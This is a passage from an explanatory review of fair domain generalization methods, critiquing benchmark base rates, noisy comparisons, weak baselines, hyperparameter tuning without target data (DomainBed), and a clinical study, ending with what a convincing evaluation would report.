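Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that finds no positives scores zero.

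GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the environments with the most errors, reached 88.2% accuracy with an F1 of 3.75%. It misclassified 11.8% of the images, so by the F1 formula it correctly recognized an elderly person in only about 2 of every 1,000 images. Its other correct answers were all "not elderly", so at least 88% of the faces, averaged over the four styles, must belong to people who are not elderly.

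A classifier that never labels anyone elderly would thus be right about 88% of the time, with no parity or equalized-odds gap. It would be useless, yet it would beat all six methods in the table on every measure shown. The fairness experiments may have used a more balanced selection of images, but Lin and colleagues don't mention one. Readers can't notice this problem without knowing the base rate.

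Accuracy can mislead in the same way on other datasets. The dataset summary in Zhao and colleagues' FEDORA paper gives the ratio between the groups' base rates but not the rates themselves. In medicine, positives are often even rarer. In a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, 4.9% of the images show pneumonia, so a classifier that never detects it is 95.1% accurate. AUROC avoids this problem because it is always 0.5 for a classifier that gives every image the same score.

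### Noise, weak baselines and incompatible measures

Lin and colleagues average three runs, but the "±" in their main tables measures how much the methods differ from one another, not how much each varies between runs. An appendix gives the variation between runs for five fairness methods trained and tested on the same mix of styles. With groups defined by race, the standard deviation of the parity gap was 0.4 to 0.6 points. In the table above, FEDORA leads FLAIR by 0.1 points and FATDM by 0.3, differences that could easily be chance.

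They count similar scores across methods as a strength of their dataset, seeing them as a sign of stability. For someone choosing a method, the similarity is closer to a weakness, because a test on which all methods score about the same can't show which is better.

Some of the baselines also look broken. On Face4FairShifts, ordinary training recognized a person's sex with 79.0% accuracy, but GroupDRO reached only 55.8%, Mixup 51.1% and MMD 46.3%. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of images, and MMD makes the distribution of representations similar across environments. Neither should reduce a network to guessing, so beating baselines like these is only weak evidence that a new method works.

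Results are harder to compare between papers because the measures differ. Acceptance rates of 10% and 7% have the same parity ratio (0.7) as rates of 50% and 35%, but the gap is 3 points in the first case and 15 in the second. When positives are rare, the gap therefore looks small, and even a small gap can make the ratio look bad. Lin and colleagues use the ratio to describe their data and the gap to score the methods. For equalized odds, they add the two gaps in error rates, while Lian and colleagues average them, which halves the figure.

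Reported results for the same method can differ widely even on the same measure. On FairFace, Jiang and colleagues reported a parity gap of 3.9 points for FEDORA, and Lin and colleagues reported 10.5.

### Environments cut from a single dataset

Zhao and colleagues divided FairFace, a single collection of photographs, into seven environments by race. Lin and colleagues object that such splits often don't change the images meaningfully. They measured the distance between environments in the features of a pretrained network and found that the four styles of Face4FairShifts were much further apart than the environments of FairFace. Splitting by race also prevents race from being the group compared for fairness, because each environment contains only one race. In addition, a developer who can collect photographs of six racial categories can normally collect the seventh.

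Face4FairShifts is open to a similar objection. Its photographs come from a celebrity dataset, most of its cartoons from a cartoon dataset, and most of its art and sketches from the web. These environments do differ, but few people need a classifier that learns to predict age from photographs, art and cartoons and is then used on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a few cartoons.

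The published statistics for the two datasets don't show whether the association between group and label ever reverses, as it did in the kitchen example. In FairFace, the ratio of base rates varies from 0.39 to 0.91 between the racial categories, so the strength of the association clearly changes. But both papers invert ratios above 1, and Lin and colleagues report correlations without their sign. So a dataset where older people are mostly men in one environment and mostly women in another would look the same in these statistics as one where they are mostly men in both.

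Large pretrained models raise another difficulty. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard benchmarks are not well separated and that CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images, does well on these benchmarks without further training. One possible reason is that its training data included similar images, in which case the test environments were not new to it.

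### Choosing the settings without the target

Every method in this field has settings to choose, such as the weight of a penalty. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. When the target environment is unseen, the only held-out data come from the training environments, and tuning on them can lead to the wrong value. In the earlier example where group and label matched for 90% of people in training, a developer who tuned a fairness penalty by accuracy on the training data would turn the penalty off.

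Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They built DomainBed, a common testing program, and used it to compare ordinary training with eight other methods on seven image datasets. They gave each method 20 random choices of settings per target and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table shows average accuracy in unseen environments for three ways of choosing the settings.

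| Data used to choose settings | Colored digits, ordinary training | Colored digits, IRM | All datasets, ordinary training | All datasets, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of each training environment | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| The target environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the settings. On the colored digits, the dataset that made IRM well known, IRM's advantage over ordinary training is almost 12 points when the settings are tuned on target data, but it vanishes when they are tuned only on held-out training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept tuning on the target only if researchers disclose it and limit how often they consult the target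 data.

The paper's ordinary networks also outperformed the best published results on four of the datasets, probably because of a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning. The paper doesn't conclude that the other methods can't work, because they might improve with the same changes.

Combining invariance with fairness makes tuning harder because the developer must also choose a balance between accuracy and parity. Lin and colleagues say which environment they held out for testing, but not how they chose the settings for the six methods.

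### Is ordinary training still hard to beat?

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the DomainBed result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) collects similar findings from several benchmarks, including the finding that ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, beat the recent methods on DomainBed. It also shows that ordinary training on pooled data is provably not the best choice when the link between input and label changes between environments and the developer knows something about each environment that the classifier can use.

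Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on data that combine sources such as video and sound. The best specialized method was slightly more accurate than ordinary training at recognizing sentiment (66.6% against 65.6%) and much more accurate at diagnosing faults in motors (78.2% against 69.9%). But the ranking of methods changed between tasks. MBCD did best on one set of kitchen videos with sound and worst on the motors, where it was slightly less accurate than ordinary training.

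*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) finds that no alternative training objective significantly beats the ordinary one on smartphone sensor data, and that several do worse.

Other papers report gains over ordinary training. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average improvement of 2.4% on five benchmarks. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on PACS, a set of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, where the best method scores 87.3%, ordinary training 83.8%, and IRM and MMD about 81%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% on PACS with ordinary training, so roughly half of the best method's 3.5-point lead could come from a weaker baseline.

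There is also no settled method for choosing a model without target data. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares ways to pick one of the 51 versions of a network saved in each of 540 training runs.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* explains ordinary training's success in a way that is more favourable to methods designed to avoid harmful shortcuts. It attributes the success to benchmarks in which the shortcuts that work in training do no harm in the target, so these methods can't show an advantage there. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that averaging over a mixed target can hide the harm. As is familiar from work on fairness, a classifier may fail badly on a small part of the target and still have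 high overall accuracy.

### An early test on hospital data

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with seven other methods on hospital data. None of the methods has a fairness constraint, so the study tests whether training a classifier to work in other environments also makes it fairer.

The X-ray classifiers were trained on collections from Boston and Stanford and tested on the Spanish one. In detecting pneumonia, ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.718. The best other method, CORAL, which matches the averages and correlations of features across environments, had 0.756. That lead is smaller than the noise, since the standard deviation for ordinary training was 0.053 over five repetitions. When one network predicted eight labels at once, ordinary training had the highest AUROC, 0.862.

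The other task was to predict deaths in intensive care, using data from 30,680 patients across the United States. A model trained elsewhere did as well on patients in the South as one trained there, so invariance could improve little. In the methods with an adjustable penalty, a strong penalty lowered performance.

Zhang and colleagues then added an artificial shortcut, a copy of the label that was wrong for about 10% of patients in training and 90% in the target. Ordinary training fell to an AUROC of 0.305, worse than guessing, and the best other method reached 0.400. In this case, better data for tuning helped far more than a better method. Choosing the settings on a separate environment where the shortcut was uninformative raised ordinary training to 0.678 and IRM to 0.733.

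The fairness test left out some patients so that deaths were much more common among men in the training data and among women in the target data. In one training region, for example, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died, compared with 10% and 50% in the target. Ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.766 and detected 25 percentage points more of the deaths among men than among women. The other methods' gaps ranged from 21 to 32 points. The method with the smallest gap also had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary training, but both differences were within the variation between runs.

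On the X-rays, one method cut the corresponding gap from 31 to 16 points, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.640 to 0.590. Zhang and colleagues note that a classifier that guesses at random is perfectly fair, so a smaller gap from a worse classifier isn't necessarily progress.

Giving the model each patient's sex worsened the results. In intensive care, the gap under ordinary training doubled to 53 points and AUROC fell to 0.652. One would expect this when sex predicts death in training and the association then reverses.

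### What speaks for the gains

The clinical result is consistent with the papers that combine the two constraints. The ablation by Lian and colleagues also found that invariance alone did little for fairness, and that the gap became small only with both penalties. An ablation is less likely to be distorted by weak baselines, because the same people train every version with the same code. This one showed the same pattern on text as on faces.

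Lian and colleagues measured fairly small gaps for both FEDORA and FATDM. Because they did not help develop either method, their results are better evidence for combining the constraints than the original papers are.

Pham and colleagues and Lian and colleagues also reported whole trade-off curves, which show whether one method is more accurate than another at the same level of fairness. A single result can look fairer merely because the method lost more accuracy. Even with a curve, a fairness method has to do better than a simple baseline, such as rejecting a random half of the people, as in the earlier flag example. That would halve an ordinary classifier's parity gap. On the age task in Face4FairShifts, it would barely reduce accuracy, because the ordinary classifier and one that always answers "no" are both about 88% accurate.

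### What a convincing test would report

A convincing test of a classifier meant for a new hospital would use at least one hospital, and preferably several, that played no part in training or tuning. It would include each group's base rate at every site, so that readers could see which group's rate was higher and what had shifted between sites. It would compare the fair method with a well-tuned ordinary classifier, a classifier that always gives the more common answer, and random mixtures of those two.

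The researchers would decide beforehand how to choose settings, including how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and would try the same number of settings for every method. They would repeat the whole procedure, including tuning, and report how much the difference between methods varies across repeats. They would report AUROC, calibration and both error rates for each group, along with the gaps between groups, so that readers could spot levelling down. Ideally, they would not have designed any of the methods themselves.

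Zhang and colleagues also recommend a comparison with a model trained on the new hospital's own data. On the Spanish X-rays, such a model had an AUROC of 0.841 for pneumonia, against 0.756 for the best method trained without that hospital's data. A locally trained model may well rely on shortcuts specific to its hospital, but that matters less if nobody plans to use it elsewhere.
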